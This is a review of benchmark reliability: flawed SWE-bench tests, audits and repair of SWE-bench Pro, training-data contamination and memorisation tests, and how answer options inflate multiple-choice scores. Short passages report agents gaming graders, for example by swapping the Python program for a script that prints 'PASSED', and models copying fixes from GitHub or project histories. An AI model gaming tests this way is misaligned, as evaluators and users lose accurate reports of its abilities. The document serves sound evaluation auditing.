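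This headline figure overstates the problem with the tests. Brand and Denain object that real bug reports often suggest a fix, and that many projects ask for one, so a task with a suggested fix is realistic. If patches for such tasks stay in, the 251 passes give a resolve rate of 10.9%, which drops to 7.5% without the 78 suspect ones. Some of the 78 may also be correct. In one example, a Django task to make an ordered set reversible, Aleithan and colleagues mark the model's patch wrong because it reverses only the keys of the underlying dictionary, while the gold patch reverses the whole dictionary. But reversing a dictionary in Python returns its keys in reverse order, so on this description the two patches do the same thing. Nine others count as suspect because they change a different file or function from the gold patch, but they could still fix the bug.

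Running code gives better evidence than reading it. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write extra tests and ran them on both the model's patch and the gold patch. Two of the researchers examined each case where the results differed. One task, from the plotting library seaborn, requires a curve-fitting function to handle missing data. The original test removes values from x and y together. A patch that drops missing values from each list separately passes this test, but it stops with an error when only x has a gap, because the lists then differ in length.

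They found 26 tasks in Verified with insufficient tests, and 92 of the 584 patches that had passed those tasks were wrong. They also found that the grading program, which reads the names of passed and failed tests from a log, could mistake a comment such as "Regression for #9362" for a test name when an entry ran over two lines. Such errors affected 54% of the tasks, though correcting them exposed only 79 more wrong patches. The effect on scores was small. The leading entry in December 2024 fell from 55.0% to 53.6%, tying it with the second-place entry.

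SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), Wang, Pradel and Liu first ran the rest of each project's tests as well. Of 877 passing patches from three agents, 7.8% failed these additional tests. Counting those failures alone lowered the agents' resolve rates by 4.5 points on average. Anyone running the benchmark could have caught them with tests that the projects already had.

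PatchDiff has a language model write tests that one of two patches passes and the other fails. Its tests showed that 29.6% of the passing patches behaved differently from the gold patch. One of these patches was for a sympy issue in which creating an ordinary point with automatic evaluation switched off raised a false error about imaginary coordinates. The gold patch corrects the check. The model's patch skips the check whenever evaluation is off, which removes the false error but also allows points that do have imaginary coordinates.

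A difference in behaviour does not always mean an error. In a sample of 77 such patches, the researchers judged 22 certainly wrong and four correct, but could not decide on the other 51, usually because the issue doesn't specify what should happen. Extrapolating from the 22 to all the patches, and adding those that only the projects' own tests had caught, suggests that about 11% of passing patches are wrong and that resolve rates are about six percentage points too high. If every undecided patch were also wrong, the share would be about 31%, so the vagueness of the issues leaves more uncertainty than the testing method does.

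*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used a more aggressive method to find gaps in the tests. A language model writes plausible but wrong patches, and the method keeps those that the current tests accept and adds new tests to reject them. This strengthened the tests for half of the tasks in Verified. Of 11,041 previously passing patches from the top 30 agents, 19.8% failed the new tests, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

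Their main example suggests that some of the new tests may be too strict. The issue is about how Django hands a password to the program that opens a PostgreSQL database. The gold patch converts the password to text first, and 25 model patches omit this step. These patches pass the original tests, which use only text passwords, but fail the new test, which uses a number. They would also crash in real use if the password were set as a number. But the issue, as Yu, Cao and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention passwords that aren't text, so Aggarwal and Hu's judges might well have flagged the new test. The method includes steps to remove tests that depend on the gold patch's details, though a language model decides which tests those are.

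All of these studies examine whether a patch works, but project maintainers expect more. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) finds that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the benchmark's tests.

### How the two kinds of error combine

Suppose a model truly fixes a share q of the tasks. If the tests reject a share a of its correct patches and accept a share b of its wrong ones, its resolve rate is q(1 − a) + (1 − q)b. Strict tests reduce the first term and lax tests increase the second.

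If the tests accept 10% of wrong patches and reject 10% of correct ones, a model that fixes 30% of the tasks scores 34%, and one that fixes 90% scores 82%. The weaker model's score rises because most of its patches are wrong and the tests accept some of them, while the stronger model's score falls because most of its patches are correct and the tests reject some of them. Real error rates vary from task to task, but this pattern probably explains why the studies of 2024 and 2025 focused mostly on inflated scores, and OpenAI's 2026 audits more on rejected solutions.

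For the top 30 entries on the public leaderboard, the stronger tests in *SWE-ABS* lower the resolve rate by an average of 14.6 points, while Aggarwal and Hu's looser tests raise it by a median of nine points. Both corrections are probably too large, since stronger tests can reject good patches and looser tests can accept bad ones. The true average could therefore be fairly close to the published one. The ranking is less reliable, since all 30 entries change places under the stronger tests and 28 move by up to ten places under the looser ones.

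In training, each wrongly graded patch is a wrong label, so the errors don't cancel out in the same way. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reports that in SWE-Gym, a set of training tasks in the same format, 1,091 of 2,265 tasks have tests that reject a valid fix.

### SWE-bench Pro and its repair

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement when it gave up on Verified in February 2026. Within a day, a post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, advised against the switch. Its author had checked 100 random tasks with Claude's help and found that the most common fault was lax tests. One task, from the forum software NodeBB, is to let users register with an invitation but no email address. Both tests supply an email address anyway, so they never check the new feature. The post also describes a fault in the tests for flipt, a program for switching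 software features on and off. The original code treated "is not one of" as if it meant "is one of", and the benchmark copied tests from that time that require this mistake, so a correct solution fails.

OpenAI published its own audit in July 2026. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious, and two separate reviews examined them. In one, AI agents inspected the code and ran the tests, and a researcher made the final decision. This review classed 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers judged each task and classed 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI summarizes the two results as about 30%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so any broken tasks among them would raise these totals.

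OpenAI sorts the faults into four types. It had already found two of them in Verified: over-strict tests, and prompts that omit a requirement the tests enforce. The third is a misleading prompt. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives the example of a task from the book catalogue OpenLibrary whose description specifies a single space where the hidden test requires two, so a model that follows the instruction will fail. These three faults lower scores. The fourth, low-coverage tests, raises them because an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers chose low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in only 4.1%.

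Excluding the low-coverage tasks, about 23% of the benchmark by the agents' count, and about 25% by the engineers', is broken in a way that should make correct solutions fail. A model that failed all of these tasks could score at most 75% to 77%. The best score was already 80.3%, so models were passing some of the broken tasks on this benchmark too. Copying partly explains this. The Decoder reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped Pro from its coding index in June after finding that some models took solutions from the projects' histories.

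OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and did not recommend a replacement. It now favours benchmarks that experienced developers write for the purpose over tasks collected from old pull requests. Artificial Analysis had already moved to Datacurve's DeepSWE test. *TestJack* (2026) finds that 29 of DeepSWE's 113 prompts leave some requirement ambiguous. This doesn't necessarily make the grades wrong, because the official tests don't always check the ambiguous part.

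Scale AI, which created SWE-bench Pro, responded in October with *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026). Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours checking the faults that automated audits had flagged. The team repaired 391 of the 731 tasks, discarded 89 and left the rest unchanged apart from general improvements to the grading program.

| Main fault | Repaired | Discarded | Example | Usual effect on scores |
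|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test requires something the instruction omits | 119 | 22 | A scanner must report an app as "Sample", but the instruction leads to "Sample.app" | Lowers |
| Instruction contradicts the test | 10 | 5 | The instruction specifies one type of input and the test supplies another | Lowers |
| Test too weak | 1 | 33 | A cache that never stores or returns anything passes | Raises |
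| Instruction gives away the solution | 18 | 4 | The instruction names the block of code to change | Raises |
| Faulty grading program or environment | 228 | 19 | An unrelated test that fails at random sinks a correct patch | Mostly lowers |
| Other | 15 | 6 | Rewording that fixes no fault | None |

Nearly half of the total of 480 consists of changes to the grading files, most of which only stop the program from running tests unrelated to the task, so the total is less bad than it sounds next to OpenAI's 30%. The two kinds of fault between instruction and test account for 156 tasks, or 21%, close to the 23–25% from OpenAI's reviews, so the benchmark's makers largely confirm the criticism. Aggarwal and Hu's two judges flag 35% of the original Pro tasks as over-strict, but Aggarwal and Hu had no Pro tasks known to be sound on which to measure false alarms.

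Scale AI repaired the instructions and almost never changed the tests. When a test required an unstated behaviour, the engineers added that behaviour to the instructions. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch, then had to write a solution from the new text alone and pass the hidden tests. This is a stronger check than asking a reviewer whether a task looks fair. However, each added requirement reveals a little more of the solution, and the LessWrong post had already criticised Pro's instructions for revealing too much. Scale AI discarded tasks where stating the requirement would have given the solution away.

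The repairs also show that many failures had come from the tasks. Dan and colleagues followed 27 tasks whose instructions had been repaired. Before the repair, 18 of them had not been solved by any model, and all of the leading systems now solve 15 of those 18. The old grading program caused other failures. In 44 runs by two models, it could not install the hidden tests because the model had edited a file that the tests also changed, in some cases correctly.

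Agents could also cheat the old program, because it ran the tests in the same environment in which the agent had worked. An agent could replace the Python program with a script that printed "PASSED" and receive full marks. The new version applies the patch to a fresh copy of the repository and blocks internet access while the agent works. In an earlier round of repairs, Scale AI found that a leading model had copied solutions from GitHub in 351 of the tasks it solved. Once the model could no longer reach the site, it solved only 237 of those tasks.

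Claude Opus 5 solves all but four of V2's 642 tasks (99.4%), and the other ten systems score between 87.2% and 99.1%. Dan and colleagues conclude that small score differences among the strongest systems no longer reflect differences in ability. They also acknowledge that blocking the internet cannot stop a model from reproducing a memorized fix, and the fixes in these repositories predate the models.

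## Testing whether models have memorised the tasks

Contamination is a model's exposure during training to a benchmark's tasks or solutions. OpenAI compares it to giving students the questions before an exam. The students may not memorise the answers, but they will do better than those who haven't seen the questions. Researchers test for contamination by asking a model for details it could know only from training, or by comparing its scores on old public tasks with its scores on new ones.

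### How the tasks get into training data

Both kinds of benchmark draw on public web pages, so a model can learn from the original material even if its developer never downloads the benchmark. Publishing the benchmark creates more copies. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) lists several ways a model can be exposed to a benchmark in training: benchmark files scraped from the web, blog posts and teaching material that discuss the questions, fine-tuning data in the same format as the benchmark, and deliberate inclusion by developers who want a higher score. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) adds paraphrases, fragments of solutions, and synthetic data (training text written by another model).

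The Olmo team publishes Olmo 3's training data, so outsiders can search it. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found that the model's reinforcement learning data contained at least 49.5% of the test items of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which the team had reported scores. The team has since fixed the error.

### Searching the training data for copies

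Developers usually look for contamination by searching for overlapping text. For GPT-3, OpenAI searched for runs of 13 words that appeared in both the test and the training data, and for GPT-4 it used runs of 50 characters.

Searches for matching text miss training examples that are worded differently. Spiesberger and colleagues looked for what they call semantic duplicates, training examples that teach a model how to solve a test task without repeating its text. For example, one task in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, is to write a function that flattens a nested list. Olmo 3's training data contains a function that does this with different names and code. The researchers found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP task and for 76% of a set of programming-contest problems. The best published filter removed 6.5% of the duplicates for the contest problems and 0.3% of those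 for MBPP.

This definition of contamination is very broad. Flattening a list is a standard exercise that a human programmer would also have met. But the duplicates can raise scores in a way that looks less like ordinary learning. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on 10,000 examples, 5% of which were rewritten versions of half the questions in MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as stories. On the other half of the questions, which the models had not seen in any form, they scored 10 to 11 points higher than models trained on clean data. The 5% share was probably too high to be typical, though. The researchers based it on how often duplicates of MBPP's common exercises occur, and they found no natural duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's data.

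Overlap searches also wrongly flag some multiple-choice questions as copies, because different questions can have the same list of options. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) describes this problem and shows that models trained on rephrased MMLU questions, which overlap searches can miss, reached GPT-4's score on the benchmark.

### Asking a model what it remembers

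Most developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders have to look for memorisation by testing the models. One early method hides a wrong option in a multiple-choice question and asks the model to fill it in. For example, one MMLU question asks how many numbers are in the list from 25 to 100. A model that can count will answer 76, but it is unlikely to produce the wrong option 22 unless it has seen the question. *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks* (2023) reports that ChatGPT's answer exactly matched the hidden MMLU option 52% of the time, and GPT-4's 57%.

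Reddy M and Karmakar repeated the test on 513 MMLU questions with six later models and got an average of 14.2%. The questions and models were different, so this doesn't show that developers have cleaned up their data. DeepSeek-R1 never reproduced an option exactly and got only 29% on ordinary MMLU questions in the same study, far below its real ability, so the program probably misread its answers. Without DeepSeek-R1, the average is 17%.

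A model can correctly guess a hidden answer option without having memorised the question. If a question asks whether each of two statements is true, a model that sees three of the four combinations can work out the last. GPT-4-Turbo wrote many of the wrong options in MMLU-Pro, and a similar model might well write the same ones. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) found that three models guessed hidden options correctly much less often in newly generated questions than in MMLU-Pro's machine-learning questions. Memorisation of the MMLU-Pro questions would explain the difference, but so would less predictable options in the new ones.

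OpenAI used a more thorough method in its February 2026 study of SWE-bench Verified. For each task, GPT-5 prompted GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had the task's ID, description, gold patch and tests, and 15 turns to draw out information about the task from the other model. It could change the instructions, supply the opening words of the reply, and adapt its approach to earlier answers. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task the reply contained, on a scale from "none" to "strong". Since GPT-5 had the solution, a second judge checked that it hadn't revealed too much of it. OpenAI's researchers also read the strong examples they published.

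The clearest example is the Django task about usernames that end in a line break. Given only the task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the issue's title almost word for word and then the whole gold patch, including both corrected patterns and the line numbers of the changes. Programming skill might explain the patch if the model had been given the issue, but nobody could work out the issue from an ID number.

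OpenAI's other two examples are weaker than it suggests. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and four lines of code from astropy, an astronomy library. But the gold patch deletes those lines, so they were in the public code before the fix, and quoting them shows only that Claude was trained on the project's code. Given part of the title of another Django issue, GPT-5.2 wrote the two lines that the fix adds. OpenAI calls this the exact gold patch, but GPT-5.2 put the lines too early, before the code that checks whether the username was passed under another name, such as email. Its version would reject valid logins on sites that pass an email address instead of a username.

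OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 500 tasks produced strong evidence. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports rates from a similar experiment. Human experts revealed each issue to a model piece by piece and compared its replies with the hidden solution. Every model tested showed signs of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks in Verified, and recalled specific parts of the patch or tests on more than 18%. The 18% figure is more convincing, because the 65% includes cases where the model only named an affected file or described the idea of the fix, which it could have inferred.

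A model's chain of thought can also show what it has memorised. One Django task has tests that require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its chain of thought that such a parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2" and decided to implement it. Django did add it in version 4.1. GPT-5.2 may have learned this from Django's release notes rather than from SWE-bench material, but either way it had information about a later version of Django that the issue didn't contain.

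GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, including this one. If it solved all 31 only by remembering such details, memory added 6.2 percentage points to its overall Verified score. The true contribution could be smaller, since some details can be inferred from the surrounding code, or larger, since memory may also have helped on fair tasks.

Another approach is to look for signs of copying in finished solutions. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) has a model solve the same task several times in separate sessions, and treats very similar answers as evidence of memory. But answers can also be similar because a simple bug often has one obvious fix. *SWE Atlas* (2026), which introduces a benchmark with tasks that include restructuring code and writing tests, compares passing answers with the human-written ones. On the test-writing tasks, they typically shared only about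 10% of their added lines. That makes wholesale copying unlikely, though a model could still have remembered which cases to test.

### Naming the faulty file from the issue alone

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models a repository's name and the text of an issue, but none of the code, and asked which file needed fixing. An answer counted as correct if it exactly matched the path of a file that the gold patch changes. OpenAI's o3 answered correctly most often.

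| Source of the issues | Number | o3 | Average of ten models | o3, when the issue contains no file path or import |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 76% | 67% | 70% |
| Rest of SWE-bench | 200 | 69% | 64% | 63% |
| Mostly newer issues in the same repositories | 217 | 59% | 50% | 50% |
| Seven other popular repositories | 245 | 55% | 50% | 47% |

Another possible explanation is that these repositories are well known. Someone who works with Django would guess that the username check is in the validators file of its authentication folder without having seen the bug report. Liang and colleagues answer that the seven other projects, which include NumPy, pandas and PyTorch, are just as popular. That weakens this explanation, but two equally popular projects can differ a lot in how easy their files are to guess.

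Newer issues from the same repositories provide a better check. If the models did well on Verified because they knew the repositories, they should do about as well on these. Instead, their average falls from 67% to 50%, no higher than their average on the other projects. So the advantage seems specific to the old issues, and there is little sign of the general bias towards SWE-bench's repositories that Liang and colleagues also claim. Some of the drop may have other causes, since projects move their files around over time and OpenAI's reviewers chose the tasks in Verified partly because their issues were clear.

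Liang and colleagues also deleted the functions that the gold patch changes and asked models to write them again from the issue and the rest of the file. In Claude 4 Opus's answers, 34.9% of five-token sequences matched the fixed code on Verified, compared with 18.2% on the newer issues. This is good evidence that the model had seen the old code. The evidence that it had seen the fixes is weaker, because most of a repaired function is the same as the broken one, and the models' answers were only a few percentage points closer to the repaired version.

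### Comparing old tasks with new ones

A model can't have memorised a task that didn't exist when it was trained. If it scores lower on new tasks than on old ones of the same difficulty, memorisation probably raised its score on the old ones. Matching the difficulty of the two sets is the hard part.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2024) built *MMLU-CF*, a replacement for MMLU's knowledge questions that they describe as contamination-free. They extracted 2.7 million multiple-choice questions from public websites and reduced them to 20,000. Then they rephrased the questions, shuffled the options and, about half the time, replaced one option with "None of the other choices". GPT-4o scored 88.0% on MMLU and 73.4% on MMLU-CF.

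Much of this gap must come from question difficulty, because Zhao and colleagues chose harder questions. They had GPT-4o rate each question's difficulty from 0 to 9 and sampled mostly around level 6, whereas nearly a third of MMLU is below level 4. The "None of the other choices" option makes a question harder even for a model that has never seen it, since the model may have to rule out every other option. The scores of the large and medium-sized models they tested also fell by fairly similar amounts, between 11 and 19 points.

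Differences between models are more informative. Meta's Llama 3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2-72B both scored about 82% on MMLU, but on MMLU-CF Llama 3 scored 68.9% and Qwen2 scored 63.7%. Qwen2 may have memorised more of MMLU, or it may be weaker on the new mix of questions. MMLU-CF is not strictly free of contamination either. Its questions came from public web pages that could also be in the training data, and the experiments with rephrased questions show that rewording gives only partial protection.

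The main sources of new software tasks are SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live, which both collect recent GitHub issues automatically and record their dates. Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (*SWE-rebench*, 2025) run every model five times in the same simple scaffold and mark any result that includes tasks older than the model. Their pipeline also produces training data. Zhang, He and colleagues (*SWE-bench Goes Live!*, 2025) began with 1,319 tasks created since January 2024, drawn from 93 repositories. Each row of the table below compares one model's scores within a single study.

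| Model | Old benchmark | Score | Newer benchmark | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | MMLU | 88.0% | MMLU-CF | 73.4% | Zhao and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 version | SWE-bench Verified | 39.7% | SWE-rebench, March–April 2025 | 21.3% | Badertdinov and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-72B | SWE-bench Verified | 11.3% | SWE-rebench, March–April 2025 | 9.3% | Badertdinov and colleagues |
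| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | SWE-bench Verified | 43.2% | SWE-bench-Live | 19.3% | Zhang and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4-mini | SWE-bench Verified | 46.8% | SWE-rebench, March 2026 | 17.3% | Chen and colleagues |

Difficulty may explain part of these gaps, because the new software tasks are harder as well as newer. The average gold patch in SWE-bench-Live changes 103 lines in three or four files, while most fixes in Verified are only a few lines long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 48% of the Live tasks that needed fewer than five changed lines in one file, but under 10% of those that needed changes to three or more files. Human reviewers also removed unfair tasks from Verified, whereas Badertdinov and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic process can leave in tasks that nobody could solve from the issue alone, which lowers scores.

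The effect nearly disappears in a fairer comparison, between older and newer tasks from the same collection. On SWE-bench-Live, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's resolve rate stayed roughly level from early 2024 to early 2025, although the oldest tasks had been public for about a year when the model came out. Badertdinov and colleagues compared 13 models on tasks from January 2025 and from March and April 2025. Only GPT-4.1 did noticeably worse on the later tasks, falling from 31.1% to 26.7%. Having a fix somewhere on GitHub doesn't seem to help a model much. But models may still have memorised tasks from Verified, which people have copied and discussed far more than ordinary pull requests.

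Zhang and colleagues also split the Live tasks by repository. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 23.0% of the 216 tasks from SWE-bench's repositories and 18.9% of the rest. They take this as a sign of overfitting to those repositories, but a gap of four points could easily be chance with only 216 tasks. Both rates are far below the model's 43.2% on Verified, so knowing the repositories can't explain most of the Verified score.

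Scores can also change a lot between one set of new tasks and the next. AI-Radar reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 51.7% of SWE-rebench's 48 tasks from January 2026 and 65.3% of the 57 tasks in the February update. Between the two, the organisers dropped a limit of 80 steps and removed worked demonstrations from the prompt, according to AI Productivity. Different tasks and test conditions were thus enough to move the score by almost 14 points, even though the tasks were new both times.

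### How many points memory adds

Even if a model recalls a task perfectly, that doesn't show that memorisation raised its score. Gemini 3 Flash has memorised the fix for Django's username check, but the fix is so simple that the model could probably have written it without having seen it.

The cleanest way to measure how much leaked questions raise a model's score is to train the same model with and without them. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) did this with a small Qwen model. Adding three copies of six benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, to its fine-tuning data raised its average score on them from 42.5% to 53.3%. A version trained on 1.2 million uncontaminated examples reached 61.2%, so a large amount of ordinary training data helped more than the leaked questions did. Outsiders can't repeat this experiment on a leading model, and its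 developer would have to pay for a second training run.

Chen and colleagues came closer to estimating the effect of memorisation on SWE-bench Verified scores by disguising the repositories. They reworded each issue, consistently renamed files, classes and functions, reordered definitions, and rewrote some of the code near the bug without changing what it did. Django's `QuerySet`, for instance, might become `LedgerSuite`. The bug and the tests stayed the same. Three models' scores fell by between 6.0 and 11.2 points on the full benchmark, and a fourth model's score fell by 14.4 points on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. Renaming caused most of the drop, while rewording the issue alone lowered scores by two points at most.

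Most of the models' extra effort went into finding the right code. In one Django task, the agent needed 217 actions instead of 37 to produce the same patch. This suggests that the models have memorised the layout of these projects more than the fixes. It is debatable whether that counts as contamination, because a human Django developer has the same advantage, and companies want coding tools with knowledge of popular libraries.

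Chen and colleagues checked whether the disguise itself made tasks harder by applying it to 110 tasks newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 17.3% of them (19 tasks) both with and without the disguise. That is reassuring, but the same proportional drop as on Verified would have been only four or five tasks, which is too few to distinguish reliably from chance.

GPT-5.4-mini scored 29.5 points lower on the new tasks than on Verified, and disguising the Verified tasks lowered its score by 11.2 points. As a rough estimate, familiarity therefore explains a bit under two fifths of the gap, and harder or faultier tasks explain most of the rest. Familiarity's share could be higher, since the model may still recognise a disguised task, or lower, since unfamiliar names would slow down anyone who knows Django, even if they had never seen the tasks.

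Vals AI lists DeepSeek V4 Pro at 97% on the Verified tasks reviewers expected to take under 15 minutes, and at 100% on the 42 they expected to take one to four hours. Memorisation could explain why the model does as well on the hard tasks as on the easy ones, but so could skill well beyond what any of the tasks require.

### Defences and their costs

The easiest defence is a canary string, a unique piece of text in every file of a benchmark. Developers can search their training data for the string and delete any document that contains it. This works only if developers search for it and everyone who copies a task also copies the string. It also can't protect SWE-bench's original pull requests, which were public long before the benchmark. OpenAI recommends canary strings along with password protection, which keeps web scrapers out of the files.

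Developers can also screen for memorised tasks after training. According to *SWE Atlas*, Anthropic checked three SWE-bench variants for such tasks when it released Claude Opus 4.7, and excluded the suspicious tasks from its headline scores. But if two developers remove different tasks, they no longer report scores on the same test.

A private test set gives stronger protection. MMLU-CF keeps 10,000 questions secret and publishes another 10,000 of similar difficulty. If models start to do better on the public half, it has probably leaked. At launch, GPT-4o scored 73.4% on both. This comparison avoids the problem of unequal difficulty, but it can miss contamination that raises scores on both halves equally. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on half of MuSR, its accuracy rose from 66% to about 87% on both halves.

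Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the questions. Independent experts found many of the faults in MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam only because the questions were public. Private questions also don't stay completely private once they are used to test a closed model, because they have to be sent to its developer's servers. OpenAI wrote new tasks in private for GDPval, a test of professional work in which experts write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the answers, and describes the approach as resource-intensive.

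Dated tasks don't need to be secret, but the organisers need another batch once a newer model has trained on them. Building a batch by hand is slow. Zhang and colleagues note that 68 experts took about a year to build one set of 1,632 tasks. Automation is faster but less reliable. SWE-rebench's software installed at least one task in only 31% of the repositories it tried. Its automatic check for unfair tests agreed with human reviewers 67% of the time, compared with 56% for always giving the more common answer. Monthly batches are also small. With 50 tasks and a resolve rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 14 points either way, larger than most of the differences between leading models.

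## Changing the question, the prompt or the scaffold

Comparing scores on old and new tasks can't fully settle what a score measures, because the tasks always differ in more than age. Researchers get a clearer answer by keeping the task the same and changing one thing about how the model receives it, such as the order of the answer options or the scaffold in which it edits code. Any reliable difference in score must then come from that change. But one change can affect a model in several ways, so a drop that looks like missing knowledge may have another cause.

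### Reordering the options

Language models sometimes change their answer to a multiple-choice question when the options are reordered, which someone who knew the answer would not do. *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (2023) gives an example in which GPT-4 switched its answer to a commonsense question from "hen house" to "outside of bedroom window". *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy* (2024) describes the same kind of test on MMLU, in which the letters A to D stay in place and the texts beside them move. Four options have 24 possible orders, too many to run on 14,000 questions, so the experiment uses two random shuffles of the whole test.

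A drop after shuffling shows that the original score depended partly on the answers' positions. One likely reason is that models favour certain positions, as *Can multiple-choice questions really be useful in detecting the abilities of LLMs?* (2024) found. Suppose a model knows 60% of the answers and picks D whenever it doesn't know. With the same knowledge, it scores 70% if the right answers are spread evenly over the four letters, 100% if they are all at D, and 60% if none are. A model that knows 95% of the answers could gain or lose only a few points, so the problem should matter less for today's leading models on MMLU. However, the 2024 experiments found no clear relation overall between a model's accuracy and how much reordering changed it, although the change was larger for GPT-3.5-turbo than for GPT-4.

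Memorisation is another possible cause, because a model that has seen MMLU in training may remember the letter of the correct option instead of the answer itself. If a model favours certain positions, some shuffles should raise its score and others should lower it, whereas if it remembers the published letters, nearly every shuffle should lower it. Two shuffles are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

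A model can also know the answer and still name the wrong letter. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) traces the choice of letter to a small set of specialised components inside the model, so this step can fail even when the model knows the answer. Small changes in score may also be noise. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) repeated the same multiple-choice test five times per model and prompt, and total scores varied by 0.2 to 1.6 points.

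The order of options affects people too. In a 2024 US election survey, reversing the options on a question about attention to politics lowered the share of people choosing one of them by 4.4 points, according to *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026). The same reversal shifted a Mistral model's answers by 10.6 points and those of several other models by almost nothing. These are opinions, though, with no right answer to keep a respondent's choice stable.

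### Hiding the question

A more drastic test is to show a model the answer options without the question. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to pick the right option this way. It scored 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is about 10%.

If the options gave away the answer to some questions and the model guessed blindly on the rest, the first group would make up about 19% of MMLU and 34% of MMLU-Pro. So MMLU-Pro's extra options, which were meant to make guessing harder, seem to have made it easier for a model that has learned what wrong options look like. Chandak and colleagues suspect this is because GPT-4-Turbo wrote many of the extra options. Their model scored 61% on an imitation of MMLU in which a language model wrote the questions and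 all the options.

A high score on this test proves that right and wrong options differ in ways a model can learn, but not that ordinary models use those differences. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone, and Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that a model may ignore such shortcuts when it can read the question.

Some of the success may require knowledge of the subject. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) found that models can sometimes infer the hidden question from the answer options alone. One model reconstructed "Which of the following is a possible effect of acid rain?" and chose the correct answer, which takes some knowledge of chemistry as well as test-taking skill.

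People's expectations also affect how worrying a score looks. In 2019, *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* reported that a model trained on the answer options alone scored 38% on school science exams, and took this as a sign that the answers were hard to guess. Chandak and colleagues treat almost the same score on MMLU as a warning.

The result weakens the case for training reward models on MMLU-Pro. If a model knows 60% of the answers and guesses blindly on the rest, correct guesses make up only about 6% of the solutions labelled "right". If it can get 23% of the unknown questions right from the options, the share of "right" solutions reached without knowing the answer rises to 13%. At 41%, that share would be 21%, slightly more than for MMLU at 39%. A reward model trained on these labels could learn to reward options that look right.

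### Removing the options

The opposite experiment keeps the question and removes the options. The model writes its own answer, and a second model checks whether it means the same as the official one. Chandak and colleagues call this answer matching. To test how well the second model grades, two of the researchers graded about 800 answers on each of MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond by hand, using web search and calculators. They kept only the questions that were clear without options and had a single right answer, which left 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA Diamond. As graders, even small recent models agreed with the humans nearly as well as the humans agreed with each other.

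They also tried several grading methods on hard mathematics problems, where a program can check a written answer. They used Scott's pi to measure how well each method agreed with the program. Like Cohen's kappa, it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Answer matching with a very small model reached 0.97. A much larger model that judged answers without seeing the official one reached 0.72, and the multiple-choice version of the same problems reached only 0.26. In 85% of the cases where multiple choice gave the wrong verdict, the model received credit for a problem it could not solve without the options.

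Without answer options, scores on the GPQA Diamond questions fell by more than 20 points, and the best model tested scored 60%. Lucky guesses explain part of the drop. A model that can answer 60% of the questions unaided and guesses among four options on the rest would score 70%. The best model lost at least ten points more than guessing explains, and those points must have come from other help that the options give.

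The options help partly by letting a model catch a mistake. Chandak and colleagues observed that models usually work out an answer first and, if it isn't among the options, try again or check the options one by one. Options can also show what kind of answer is expected, but the researchers had removed the questions that depended on this. A drop in score when the options are removed therefore shows that the multiple-choice score overstates how often a model can produce the answer unaided, which is what most users need. It doesn't show that the model lacked the relevant knowledge, since recognising an answer takes knowledge too.

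The format also affects the ranking. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up when they had to write their answers instead of choosing from options, while some open models, such as Google's Gemma 3 27B on MMLU-Pro, moved down. Testing with written answers costs about the same as multiple choice, because models write less when they have no options to go through, which roughly offsets the cost of grading.

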